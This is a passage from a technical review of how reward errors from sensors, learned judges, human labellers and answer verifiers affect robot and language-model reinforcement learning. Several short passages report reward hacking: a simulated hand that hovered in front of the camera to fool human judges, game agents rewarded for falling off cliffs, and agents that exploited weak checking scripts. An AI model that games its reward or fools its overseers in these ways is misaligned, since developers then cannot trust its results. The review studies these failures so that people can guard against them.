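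With the simpler of the two algorithms that Lupu and colleagues tried, the robot learned to walk at 2 to 4 centimetres per second. The program communicates with the robot every twentieth of a second, and at 3 centimetres per second the robot moves 1.5 millimetres in that time. If each position measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the error in the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of √2 millimetres, or about 1.4. The noise in a single reward computed from that difference would be almost as large as the movement.

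Most of this noise cancels over several steps. If a reading places the robot 1 millimetre too far forward, one reward is 1 millimetre too high and the next is 1 millimetre too low. For the simpler algorithm, Lupu and colleagues sum ten of these rewards, with slight discounting, before the agent receives them. The errors in the intermediate positions almost vanish from the sum, leaving about 1.4 millimetres of noise against 15 millimetres of movement. An algorithm that learns from each small step separately has to average out the noise itself, so it needs more data.

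The errors cancel only because backward movement earns a negative reward. If the formula rewarded movement in either direction, every error would count as progress. Along one axis, a robot standing still would appear to move 1.1 millimetres per step, or 2.3 centimetres per second, which is as fast as some of the real walking.

### Readings that arrive late

Time can stop in a simulator while the agent chooses an action, but not on a real robot. *A Concise Introduction to Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (2022) points out that the agent on a real robot is therefore always working with old readings. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018), which reports experiments with a UR5 industrial arm, concludes that delays generally harm learning and that performance can be very sensitive to them.

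A late reading can lead an algorithm to credit the wrong action. Schenck and Fox recorded the scale twice a second, so its delay lasted one or two steps. If the robot tilts the cup at step 3 and turns it upright at step 5, the water from the tilt may not register until step 5. An algorithm that pairs each action with the latest reading would then credit that water to the upright turn. On later attempts, the robot might turn the cup upright too early because the algorithm has learned to associate that action with filling the bowl.

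Schenck and Fox solved this by giving the robot several past states instead of only the latest one. Both the policy and the model that predicted the effects of the robot's actions used this history. As long as the history covered a longer time than the delay, the robot could connect a rise in weight with the tilt that caused it. Training took about 25 rounds, and the method worked for every starting amount of water they tried.

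Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested how delays affect two algorithms on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and walking with two-legged, four-legged and humanoid bodies. They delayed observations by up to 20 steps and rewards by up to 100. Both algorithms were much less sensitive to late rewards than to late observations, and in most tasks performance dropped significantly only when rewards were about 100 steps late. The exception was the humanoid, whose performance fell quickly at large delays.

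These results probably understate the danger for a task like plug insertion, where the robot gets a single reward for success. The simulated tasks give rewards throughout the episode, and in steady walking the action that wrongly receives the credit is often much like the one that earned it. With a single reward, if the sensor settles only after the attempt has ended, the software may record a failure or give the reward to the first action of the next attempt. A single slow sensor can also delay both the observation and the reward. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed the observations by n steps, the agent received r(sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ), the reward for an old state combined with the current action.

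Processing sensor readings can also add a delay. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung a small humanoid from a robot arm on elastic ropes and trained it to swing. They took the last 1,000 readings from a force sensor on the arm, found the dominant frequency and rewarded the humanoid when the force at that frequency was close to a target strength. Slow drift in the sensor's zero point barely affects the measured strength of the swing, because the drift appears near zero frequency. But the reward responds only gradually to a better movement, as new readings replace old ones.

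### Sensors added for training

Hu and colleagues note that a physical robot often has no way to measure its own overall speed or the external forces on it. They used the arm and a treadmill to supply the missing measurements. When the humanoid walked on the treadmill, its body stayed in almost the same place, so motion capture would have shown a speed near zero. Hu and colleagues rewarded it according to the speed of the belt instead:

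reward = exp(−100·(v − target)²)

The target walking speed was 0.15 metres per second. A control loop used the pull on the arm and the lean of the robot's body to match the belt's speed to the robot's. If the belt ran 0.05 metres per second too slow while the robot walked at the target speed, the reward would be 0.78 instead of 1. Twenty minutes of training on the real robot still doubled its walking speed, so belt speed was a good enough approximation of walking speed for that task.

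Other laboratories attach sensors to the objects that the robot handles. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016), the standard method for opening a door relied on an inertial unit in the handle, and the experimenters treated its reading as the true reward when they tested a reward based on images. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016) attached a sensor to the door frame and trained robots to open the door without human demonstrations. Lin and colleagues describe a second robot arm, covered with a cloth, that holds the object firmly, so that the position of its gripper gives the position of the object.

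These arrangements suit rigid objects, because a few numbers describe their position. One angle shows how far a door has opened. A rope can bend anywhere, and even the simplified 15-link rope that Lin and colleagues simulated needed 30 numbers to specify the goal. They point out that measuring the full state of a rope or a cloth would require sensors on every part of it. The sensors would also add weight and stiffness, so the robot would be learning to handle an object that behaves differently. Food is even harder to measure because a robot may have to cut or cook it, and so are granular materials because nobody can put a marker on every grain of rice.

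A scale avoids the problem if only the amount matters. Schenck and Fox could not have put markers on water, but weighing the bowl gave them the only quantity they needed. A scale could not measure how evenly a robot had spread the rice over a tray.

The extra sensors are also expensive and slow to set up, as Lin and colleagues note, so they usually stay in the laboratory. Without them, a robot outside the laboratory has no reward signal and cannot keep learning if the doors there have stiffer handles.

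### Sequences of detected events

Some tasks require several events in the right order. A robot might have to fetch coffee and then take it to an office, so its reward for reaching the office depends on whether it got the coffee first. A reward machine tracks this progress with a small diagram of stages. Each detected event can move the robot from one stage to another, and the reward depends on the move. If the detector reports coffee when there is none, the error persists because the machine moves to the next stage, and the robot goes to the office empty-handed.

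Most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect detectors. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) argued that robot sensors are seldom perfect and introduced a method called Prob-IRM. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended Prob-IRM to larger tasks and continuous movement.

The paper describes each detector by its sensitivity, the probability that it fires when the event occurs (1 − FNR), and its specificity, the probability that it does not fire otherwise (1 − FPR). In one of its worked examples, both are 0.99, which gives a Youden's J of 0.98.

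Even this detector's reports of rare events are mostly false. Suppose an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 steps. In 100,000 steps there are 100 real events, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also fires on 1% of the other 99,900 steps, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 detections, about 9%, are correct. In the worked example, coffee machines occupy 2 of the 108 squares on a grid, and a detection is correct 65% of the time.

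Prob-IRM therefore treats a detection as evidence. It works as follows:

1. At each step, Bayes' rule combines the detector's output with the frequency of the event to give the probability that the event really occurred.
2. The agent uses these probabilities to maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each stage of the reward machine. After one detection of coffee in the example, the belief is about 65% that it has the coffee and 35% that it is still at the start.
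3. The reward at each step is the rise in the probability that the task is complete, minus the rise in the probability that it has failed for good. A further term rewards progress towards the final stage.
4. To learn the machine itself, the program draws ten possible event sequences from each recorded episode, including each event with its estimated probability. A logic-based learning program then looks for a simple machine that accounts for as many of the sequences as possible, giving more weight to those drawn often. It can ignore rare sequences, which may be the result of false detections.
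5. If the belief at the end of an episode disagrees too much, on average, with the actual outcome, the program learns a new machine.

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on six simulated tasks, three on the office grid and three in which a ball had to touch other moving balls in a given order. In the main tests, 100%, 90% or 80% of the detections of the first required events were correct, and the detectors for all other events made no errors. Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent that had a correct, handwritten reward machine from the start, though it often took longer to learn. It did clearly worse only at 80%, on the task of visiting four places in order, where one set of maps was especially difficult. An earlier method that treated every detection as correct did well on most tasks with perfect detectors and much worse with noisy ones. An agent that relied on a neural network's memory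 instead of a reward machine never solved the office tasks reliably.

The detectors in these tests were better than "80% correct" suggests. For an event as rare as finding coffee on the grid, 80% of detections are correct only if sensitivity and specificity are both about 99.5%. Parac and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, using simple classifiers trained on data from 1,000 random episodes as detectors. The classifiers' errors varied from event to event. Neither Prob-IRM nor the agent with the handwritten machine reached its best performance with these classifiers, although Prob-IRM was only slightly behind.

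Longer sequences are also harder to learn. With all detectors at 80%, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle at four and did very badly at five. Each added event is another opportunity for a detection error, so the probability of recording an episode without errors falls exponentially with the length of the task.

The agent updates its belief as if every reading were new evidence, even when it hasn't moved. In one example, an agent pushes against a wall beside the coffee machine while the detector keeps firing, and its belief that it has the coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%. If a fault produced the same false detection each time, waiting would make the agent more confident in a false belief. Parac and colleagues found that this had little effect in their simulations, but on a real robot, a smeared lens or a drifting force sensor could produce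 the same error repeatedly.

Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether the task succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. The method can tolerate a detector that is wrong about the coffee, but only if the agent is reliably told whether the coffee reached the office.

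## Success judged by cameras, learned models and people

Success at a task, such as delivering coffee to an office, is often easier to see than to measure, so many robots that learn outside a simulator get their reward from camera images. A success classifier judges the images for one task, while a robot reward model can judge them for almost any short task that can be described in a sentence. A person can also judge the images in both cases.

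### From video to reward

A success classifier usually has two parts. A network already trained on a large collection of photographs reduces the camera image to a list of numbers, and a small final layer combines these into a single score, z. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score into a probability of success, and the robot receives a reward of 1 if p is above a threshold. Training adjusts the final layer until p is high for images that people labelled as successes and low for the rest. Because the labels do not specify which part of the image shows success, the classifier may learn to reward the absence of the operator's hand if the hand appears in most of the failure images and in none of the successes.

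A single odd frame can end an episode with a false reward. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires p to exceed 0.95 on two consecutive frames. The robots run at ten steps a second, so this rule filters out brief flicker but not errors that last longer, such as those caused by a smear on the lens.

A reward model starts from a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text and can answer written questions about a video. A program gives it some frames and the robot's instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and converts its answer into a reward. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asks the model whether the robot has completed the instruction and uses the probability it assigns to "yes". The model in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores the final state from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a perfect result. A score of 4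 means that only one minor requirement is missing. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress throughout the attempt as a number between 0 and 1.

These models use few frames. Robometer takes eight at a time, so the frames from a 20-second attempt are nearly three seconds apart. If a robot knocks a cup over and the cup rights itself between two frames, the model's input doesn't show the fall.

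### How robots leave the judge's training data

A judge's accuracy on test images applies to the attempts that supplied those images, but training changes how the robot behaves and therefore what the camera records. Liang and colleagues say reward models so often have to score unfamiliar behaviour because exploration takes the robot into positions that no demonstrator would choose, and because small errors add up until the scene looks like nothing in the training data. As with any state-dependent corruption, training on the reward then steers the robot towards the unfamiliar scenes that the judge scores too high.

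People mostly record robots succeeding, which makes it harder to train a model to judge success. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot episodes, consists of demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues gave every episode they took from it the top score of 5. A model trained only on those episodes could score them all correctly by always predicting 5.

Guo and colleagues measured this kind of bias toward predicting success in a related model, which predicts a video of what will happen if the robot makes a given series of movements. After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, the model predicted success for 11 of 20 manipulations that had failed. When they added the robot's own attempts to the training data, that number fell to 1. The number of successful manipulations it wrongly predicted would fail rose slightly, from 2 to 4 of 30.

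Recordings of real failures are scarce for most robots, so Lee and colleagues made artificial ones from recordings of successes. For some, they kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, shows no progress if the instruction is to clean the pot. For others, they cut the video short so that the robot stops before it has finished. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale, even though the model still trained on more than 7,000 real attempts with human scores. Those attempts all came from one type of robot arm. The model stayed accurate on that arm, but evidently learned little from the real failures about failures on other robots.

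Artificial failures also differ from real failures in training. They show a competent robot doing the wrong thing or stopping early, whereas a robot that is still learning fumbles, slips and gets stuck.

### False positives and false negatives

In 2019, Lin and colleagues argued that false positives do more harm than false negatives. A robot rewarded for a failure may learn to repeat it, but a robot that gets no reward for one success can still learn the task from others, though perhaps more slowly.

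They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a target point. In some runs they randomly relabeled a fraction of the failures as successes (false positives), and in others they did the reverse (false negatives). The arm learned the task even with a very high false negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate rose.

However, false negatives did less harm in this experiment than they might in others, because the algorithm used goal relabelling, which takes a point that the arm happened to reach and treats it afterwards as if it had been the target. This supplies a steady stream of successes, so the arm could learn even if many successes were missed. Lin and colleagues used the same method with a reward that is positive only when the camera image matches the goal image exactly. That reward has no false positives but a great many false negatives, and they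 note that without relabelling they would expect it never to be positive.

A rise of 0.2 in either error rate lowers Youden's J by the same amount, so J doesn't predict any asymmetry. The difference comes from how much noise each error adds. The table gives the number of attempts a robot needs with each of two grips to identify the better one 95% of the time, if their success rates are five percentage points apart and the judge's errors are random.

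| True success rates | Perfect judge | FPR of 20% | FNR of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 150 | 650 | 190 |
| 90% and 95% | 150 | 190 | 650 |

When the robot rarely succeeds, nearly every attempt is a failure that the judge could mistake for a success, and false rewards can outnumber real ones. When it nearly always succeeds, most of the judge's mistakes are false negatives, which can outnumber the real failures. So if the errors are random, false positives do more harm early in training and false negatives do more harm later. Errors that the robot can exploit are harmful at any stage.

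Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied exploitable errors in three games. Their reward came from an older kind of model that converts both the agent's behaviour and the instruction into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The reward depended on the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u and v:

similarity = u·v / (‖u‖·‖v‖)

A high similarity score means that the behaviour and the instruction have much in common, not that the agent succeeded. For example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words. Similarity scores stayed high when Huang and colleagues played recordings backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two tasks or left out half of what the agent was supposed to do. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

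In a navigation game called Minigrid, an agent with no extra reward scored 24.9, and one with a bonus for visiting new situations scored 55.5. Two agents with similarity rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4, both worse than the agent with no extra reward. Agents with similarity rewards also did worse than that baseline in Crafter, a survival game, while in Montezuma's Revenge the differences were small.

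They also compared false negatives with false positives. One version of the reward omitted a percentage of the real subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small one-off reward at the same percentage of locations on the map. The false positives did more damage, but there were also far more of them, because a map has far more locations than subgoals. Their theoretical argument shows that false positives raise an upper limit on how much performance the agent can lose and that false negatives do not, but the agent's actual loss may be far below that limit.

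To remedy this, they gave the reward for each instruction only once, and only if the similarity exceeded a threshold set using known successes. The one-time limit removes the incentive to hover and collect the same reward repeatedly. In Minigrid, these changes raised the weaker agent's score from 12.4 to 31.2. In Crafter, they raised it from 9.4 to 10.7, still well below the 16.8 of the agent with no extra reward.

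As Lin and colleagues state, preferring false negatives makes sense only if some successes still earn a reward. If a robot happens to succeed five times in its first day and the judge misses 20% of successes at random, the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 3,000. With a false negative rate of 90%, it is 59%. Misses with a common cause are worse. If the gripper hides the plug in every successful insertion, a strict judge may miss all five, leaving the robot with no rewarded successes to learn from.

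Huang and colleagues concede that their tasks, where real rewards were extremely rare, may exaggerate the harm of false positives, and that rewarding a partly correct attempt can help an agent explore. For example, a robot that has never moved a drawer would do well to repeat whatever got it half open, even though a half-open drawer is not a success.

### RoboReward's test of 22 models

This may be one reason why graded scores work well. Lee and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated tasks, where the software provides the true outcome, and then trained robots with them. Models that scored progress continuously or on a five-point scale led to nearly the same performance as the true reward. A pass-or-fail model did clearly worse. The true reward was also pass or fail, so the format alone can't explain the gap. Perhaps a graded model's errors do less damage, because scoring a near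 miss as a success makes the reward wrong by one point instead of by its full value.

They then tested whether a more accurate reward model produces a better robot by training robots with versions of the five-point model from different stages of its training. They measured each version's accuracy by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the correct one. Accuracy and final performance had a correlation of 0.83, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variation in performance.

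That relationship is strong, but it may be weaker for unrelated models, because versions of one model probably make similar mistakes in different amounts. The measure also counts scores that are too high and too low equally, so scoring a complete failure as 3 counts the same as scoring a perfect result as 3. Two models with equal errors could therefore have very different effects on a robot that seldom succeeds.

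For real robots, Lee and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, and a person checked the score of each one. They tested 22 vision-language models, including two of their own, RoboReward 4B and 8B, named for their billions of parameters. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average error, all sources | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
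| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If the five scores were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2, and one that guessed at random would average 1.6. The best models are clearly better than that, but an error of two-thirds of a point is large when a 4 means a near miss and a 5 means a success.

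The RoboArena column is probably the better guide to how a model would do in reinforcement learning. It covers 1,000 human-scored attempts by real robot policies, so the failures happened naturally. Most of the leading models did worse on it. It has little influence on the overall ranking because it is only one of 23 equally weighted data sources.

GPT-5 mini's second place may also overstate its ability, because Lee and colleagues used the same model to plan the artificial failures and to reject examples whose scores didn't match its assessment. On RoboArena, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B, the model they used to build RoboReward 8B.

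The newest models in the test date from late 2025, so the ranking is about a year old. Later models may well do better, but newer or larger general-purpose models are not always more accurate. GPT-5.2 had a larger overall error than GPT-5, which had a larger one than GPT-5 mini. Accuracy also varies greatly between tasks. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel. Testing a model on the robot it will be used with is therefore better than relying on its average error.

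For the last test, on a real robot arm, Lee and colleagues started with a policy that rarely succeeded at either of two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. They trained it on each task for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts. In each run, the rewards came from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. They then measured success over 20 trials per task.

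| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Twenty trials are too few to settle the smaller differences. On the monkey task, the person's rewards led to 15 successes and RoboReward's to 10, and two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in seven. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the same task, 10 successes against 2, is much harder to attribute to chance. The person also gave rewards of only 0 or 1, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5, so the comparison with the person doesn't isolate the effect of reward accuracy.

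Gemini scored failures too high and a success too low. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the arm collapsed beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and to another in which the monkey was still hanging above the towel. It gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer opened. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the video of the collapsed arm, its description correctly listed the objects on the table, including a can of green beans, but also included the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. This usually happens when a gripper approaches a handle, but it did not happen here, and it was the only part of the description that mattered for the reward.

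### Improving the judge

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Guo and colleagues compared their reward model's yes-or-no answers with human labels for 40 attempts. The model labelled 8 of the 18 failures as successes and 7 of the 22 successes as failures, which gives a false positive rate of 44%, a false negative rate of 32% and a J of only 0.24. They then counted an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of false positives.

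A higher threshold also rejects some genuine successes, but here they could be replaced. The robot learned by imitating successful attempts, most of which came from the video-predicting model and not from a real arm, so if the judge wrongly rejected one, a computer could generate another. On a real arm, each rejected success would have wasted an attempt. Average success over five tasks rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a robot that imitated only its successes on the real arm. These figures measure the whole system and don't show how much the threshold contributed.

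No threshold can help if the judge is more confident about a failure than about a success. For that, the judge has to put attempts in the right order, which is what Liang and colleagues set out to improve. It is hard to say whether a robot that dropped the cup was 30% or 45% finished, but easy to say that it did worse than one that put the cup on the shelf. They therefore trained Robometer on comparisons as well as on progress:

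1. For a successful demonstration, the correct progress rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of the video.
2. For a pair of videos, the model estimates the probability that the first does the task better. The penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one.
3. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain a video of a different task, which should earn no progress, or a success in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

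The comparisons let them use failed attempts that nobody had scored. They measured the ordering with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On robots and scenes outside the training data, a version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. Yet all three versions tracked progress in successful videos almost equally well, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, so a high correlation on successful videos does not show that a model can recognise a bad attempt.

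On a real arm, Liang and colleagues started from a policy with a 20% success rate. Training with Robometer raised it to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, the success rate was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode and reinforced the mistake. The test was hard for RoboReward because its developers had trained it to score finished episodes, and here it also had to supply rewards during episodes and determine when to end them. Each figure again comes from 20 trials.

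A better-trained judge can still go out of date when the scene changes. Zhang and colleagues changed the scene twice while a small arm was learning to push candy, and again while it was learning to put away a medicine box. They updated the success classifier as training went on, using the moments when a human operator confirmed a success:

1. An image that the operator confirms becomes a positive example. Every other image becomes a provisional negative, even if the classifier itself rewarded it. The classifier's own mistakes therefore can't become examples of success.
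2. A new version goes into use only if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, exceeds 92% on images held back from training.
3. Even then, the working classifier moves only a tenth of the way towards the new version, so the reward never changes abruptly.

By the end of training, the updated classifier's balanced accuracy was about 96% for the candy and 91% for the medicine box. A classifier that stayed fixed fell to 46% and 40%, slightly worse than chance. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so J was about 0.92 and 0.82 with updating, and −0.08 and −0.20 without it.

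The scores somewhat overstate the updated classifier's lead, because they measure agreement with the same confirmations it learned from, partly on the same images. But the updates also improved the robots' success rates under changed lighting, from 70% to 93% on candy pushes and from 47% to 73% on medicine-box attempts. Zhang and colleagues did not change rewards already in the replay buffer, so any false rewards from before an update remained there.

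### When a person is the judge

All these methods need people to label the videos, check the benchmark or press a button when the robot succeeds. For inserting a plug into a socket, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-ResRL*, used the operator's verdict as the true reward instead of a classifier. A plug that was not fully in could look finished on camera, but the operator could see the gap. Success across their tasks averaged more than 95% after an hour and a half of training.

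The operator's advantage there came partly from being beside the robot. A person in that position sees the scene from a different angle than the camera and can lean over to check, so their errors are unlikely to coincide with the camera's. A person who judges the same video as the classifier doesn't have that advantage.

People also make mistakes that a classifier then learns. An operator who confirms a success one second late, on a robot that works at ten steps a second, adds about ten images of a finished task to the negatives. Missed confirmations do more harm if they are more common in some places than in others. Zhang and colleagues express this as

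P(confirmed) = q · P(success)

where q is the probability that the operator confirms a success. If q is the same everywhere, the classifier's scores are too low but still in the right order. Suppose instead that a robot succeeds in 60% of attempts at a cluttered spot, where the operator notices half the successes, and in 40% at a clear one, where the operator notices 90%. Confirmations then follow 30% of attempts at the cluttered spot and 36% at the clear one, and the classifier learns to prefer the place where the robot does worse.

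In the RoboReward benchmark, one person reviewed each episode and saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting it on the same screen. A reviewer in a hurry might well accept a wrong score because the explanation was plausible.

Robots can also learn to exploit human judges. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour, mentions systems that got round human oversight of physical manipulation. In the best-known example of this kind, from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. Its reward came from people who chose the better of two short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

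The people were comparing attempts, which is usually easier than scoring them, and were presumably paying attention, but a flat image contains little information about depth. Training rewarded whatever looked most like a grasp to them. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge how far away the hand was. A second camera at the side would also have shown that the hand wasn't grasping the object, unless some position looked right from both cameras.

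## Reward errors in coding, mathematics and computer tasks

Checking a mathematics answer seems easier than judging a robot's grasp, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers of language models use such a program, called a verifier, to give a reward of 1 to answers that pass its check and 0 to those that fail. Verifiers also make mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much harm the mistakes do.

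### Sampling, checking and comparing

The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training problem, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16. They differ because the model chooses among likely words at random.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
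4. An update to the model makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose three of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.77. If the verifier rejects one of the correct answers because of its format, that answer's advantage becomes −0.58, and the update makes it less likely. If all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

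Step 3 also removes any constant added to every reward. A language model can't collect extra reward by stalling, the way the robot hovering above the socket did, because the verifier checks each answer only once.

### How verifiers go wrong

Some verifiers reject correct answers that are written differently from the reference answer. A simple text comparison, for example, rejects "1/2" if the reference answer is "0.5". According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers almost never pass a wrong answer in mathematics, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Acceptance also depends heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten correct answers.

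The reference answer can be wrong, as it is for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. The verifier then rejects correct answers and rewards any answer that repeats the error.

In programming, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A sorting function that fails only on lists with repeated values will pass if no test contains such a list. When researchers gave the HumanEval benchmark 80 times as many tests, the measured success rates of some models fell by more than a fifth. Tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report that 62% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

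When a simple rule can't check an answer, another language model can judge it, though some judges approve an answer that consists of a single colon. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a Youden's J (1 minus the two error rates) of 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a J of 0.90.

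When an agent carries out a task on a computer, a script often checks the result. A script that looks only for a file with the right name, for example, would reward an empty file. Across 13 leading models, between 0% and 22.3% of attempts exploited a weakness in such scripts. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found audits of these scripts but no studies of how the scripts' errors affect training. The evidence on training comes mainly from mathematics and code.

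### Why the sign of J matters

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues ask whether verifier errors only slow learning down or can also change where it ends. Their analysis follows p, the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. It assumes that the error rates are the same for all wrong answers and for all correct ones. It also uses z, the log-odds of a wrong answer, because that is what an update changes directly:

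p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The effect of one update follows in four steps:

1. Since a correct answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one FPR, the average reward is q = (1 − FNR) − J·p, and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
2. Subtracting q and dividing by σ gives the average advantages, which are J·p/σ for a correct answer and −J·(1 − p)/σ for a wrong one. The difference between them is J/σ.
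3. A wrong answer with advantage A moves z by an amount proportional to A·(1 − p), and a correct one moves it by −A·p. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives an average movement of −p(1 − p)·J/σ.
4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate of η, the result is

change in p = −η·(J/σ)·[p(1 − p)]²

Everything on the right except J is positive. If J is positive, p falls and the model improves. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall. If J is negative, wrong answers have the higher average advantage, so p rises. The change is also zero when p is 1, because a model that never solves a problem has no correct answers to reinforce.

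The equation implies that if J is positive, p eventually approaches 0, as it would with a perfect verifier. With a J of 0.5, learning takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues conclude that this noise affects the rate of learning but not its final outcome.

That conclusion depends on the training setup. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles where the effect of the rewards balances the effect of the penalty. A lower J weakens the effect of the rewards, so the model ends up closer to the original, and noise lowers its final accuracy as well as slowing its learning.

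### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit tests as correct and flipped their results at random, independently for each answer. They did five runs of 1,410 updates for each setting, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

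| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Training switched from improving the model to harming it at the point the theory predicted. The model still improved with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost nearly all its ability when J was −0.1.

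Every noisy run was still less accurate than the clean one when training stopped, so the experiment did not show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what would have happened with more training. They tested only one model and one kind of task. Their software also gave a reward of 0 to any answer over the length limit, which could have added false negatives, especially in the runs that were getting worse.

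The two runs with a J of 0.3 show that the type of error matters too. Rad and colleagues link the difference to their prediction for the late stages of training, but by that prediction the verifier with no false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. Their equation does explain the result early in training, when most answers are wrong. At a success rate of 12.8%, σ is 0.19 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.44 for the one with only false positives, so J/σ is more than twice as large for the first. The advantage is smaller in groups of only eight answers, but it remains. This matches the finding for robots that random false positives do more harm while successes are rare.

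*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar difference for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At a J of 0.9, random false positives lowered its average score on six benchmarks by 1.6 points, and random false negatives by 0.6 points.

### Training on wrong reference answers

Some earlier results had suggested that language models could tolerate much worse rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves an average J of 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the flips. When 50% were flipped, making J zero, the model did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B, from another model family, collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

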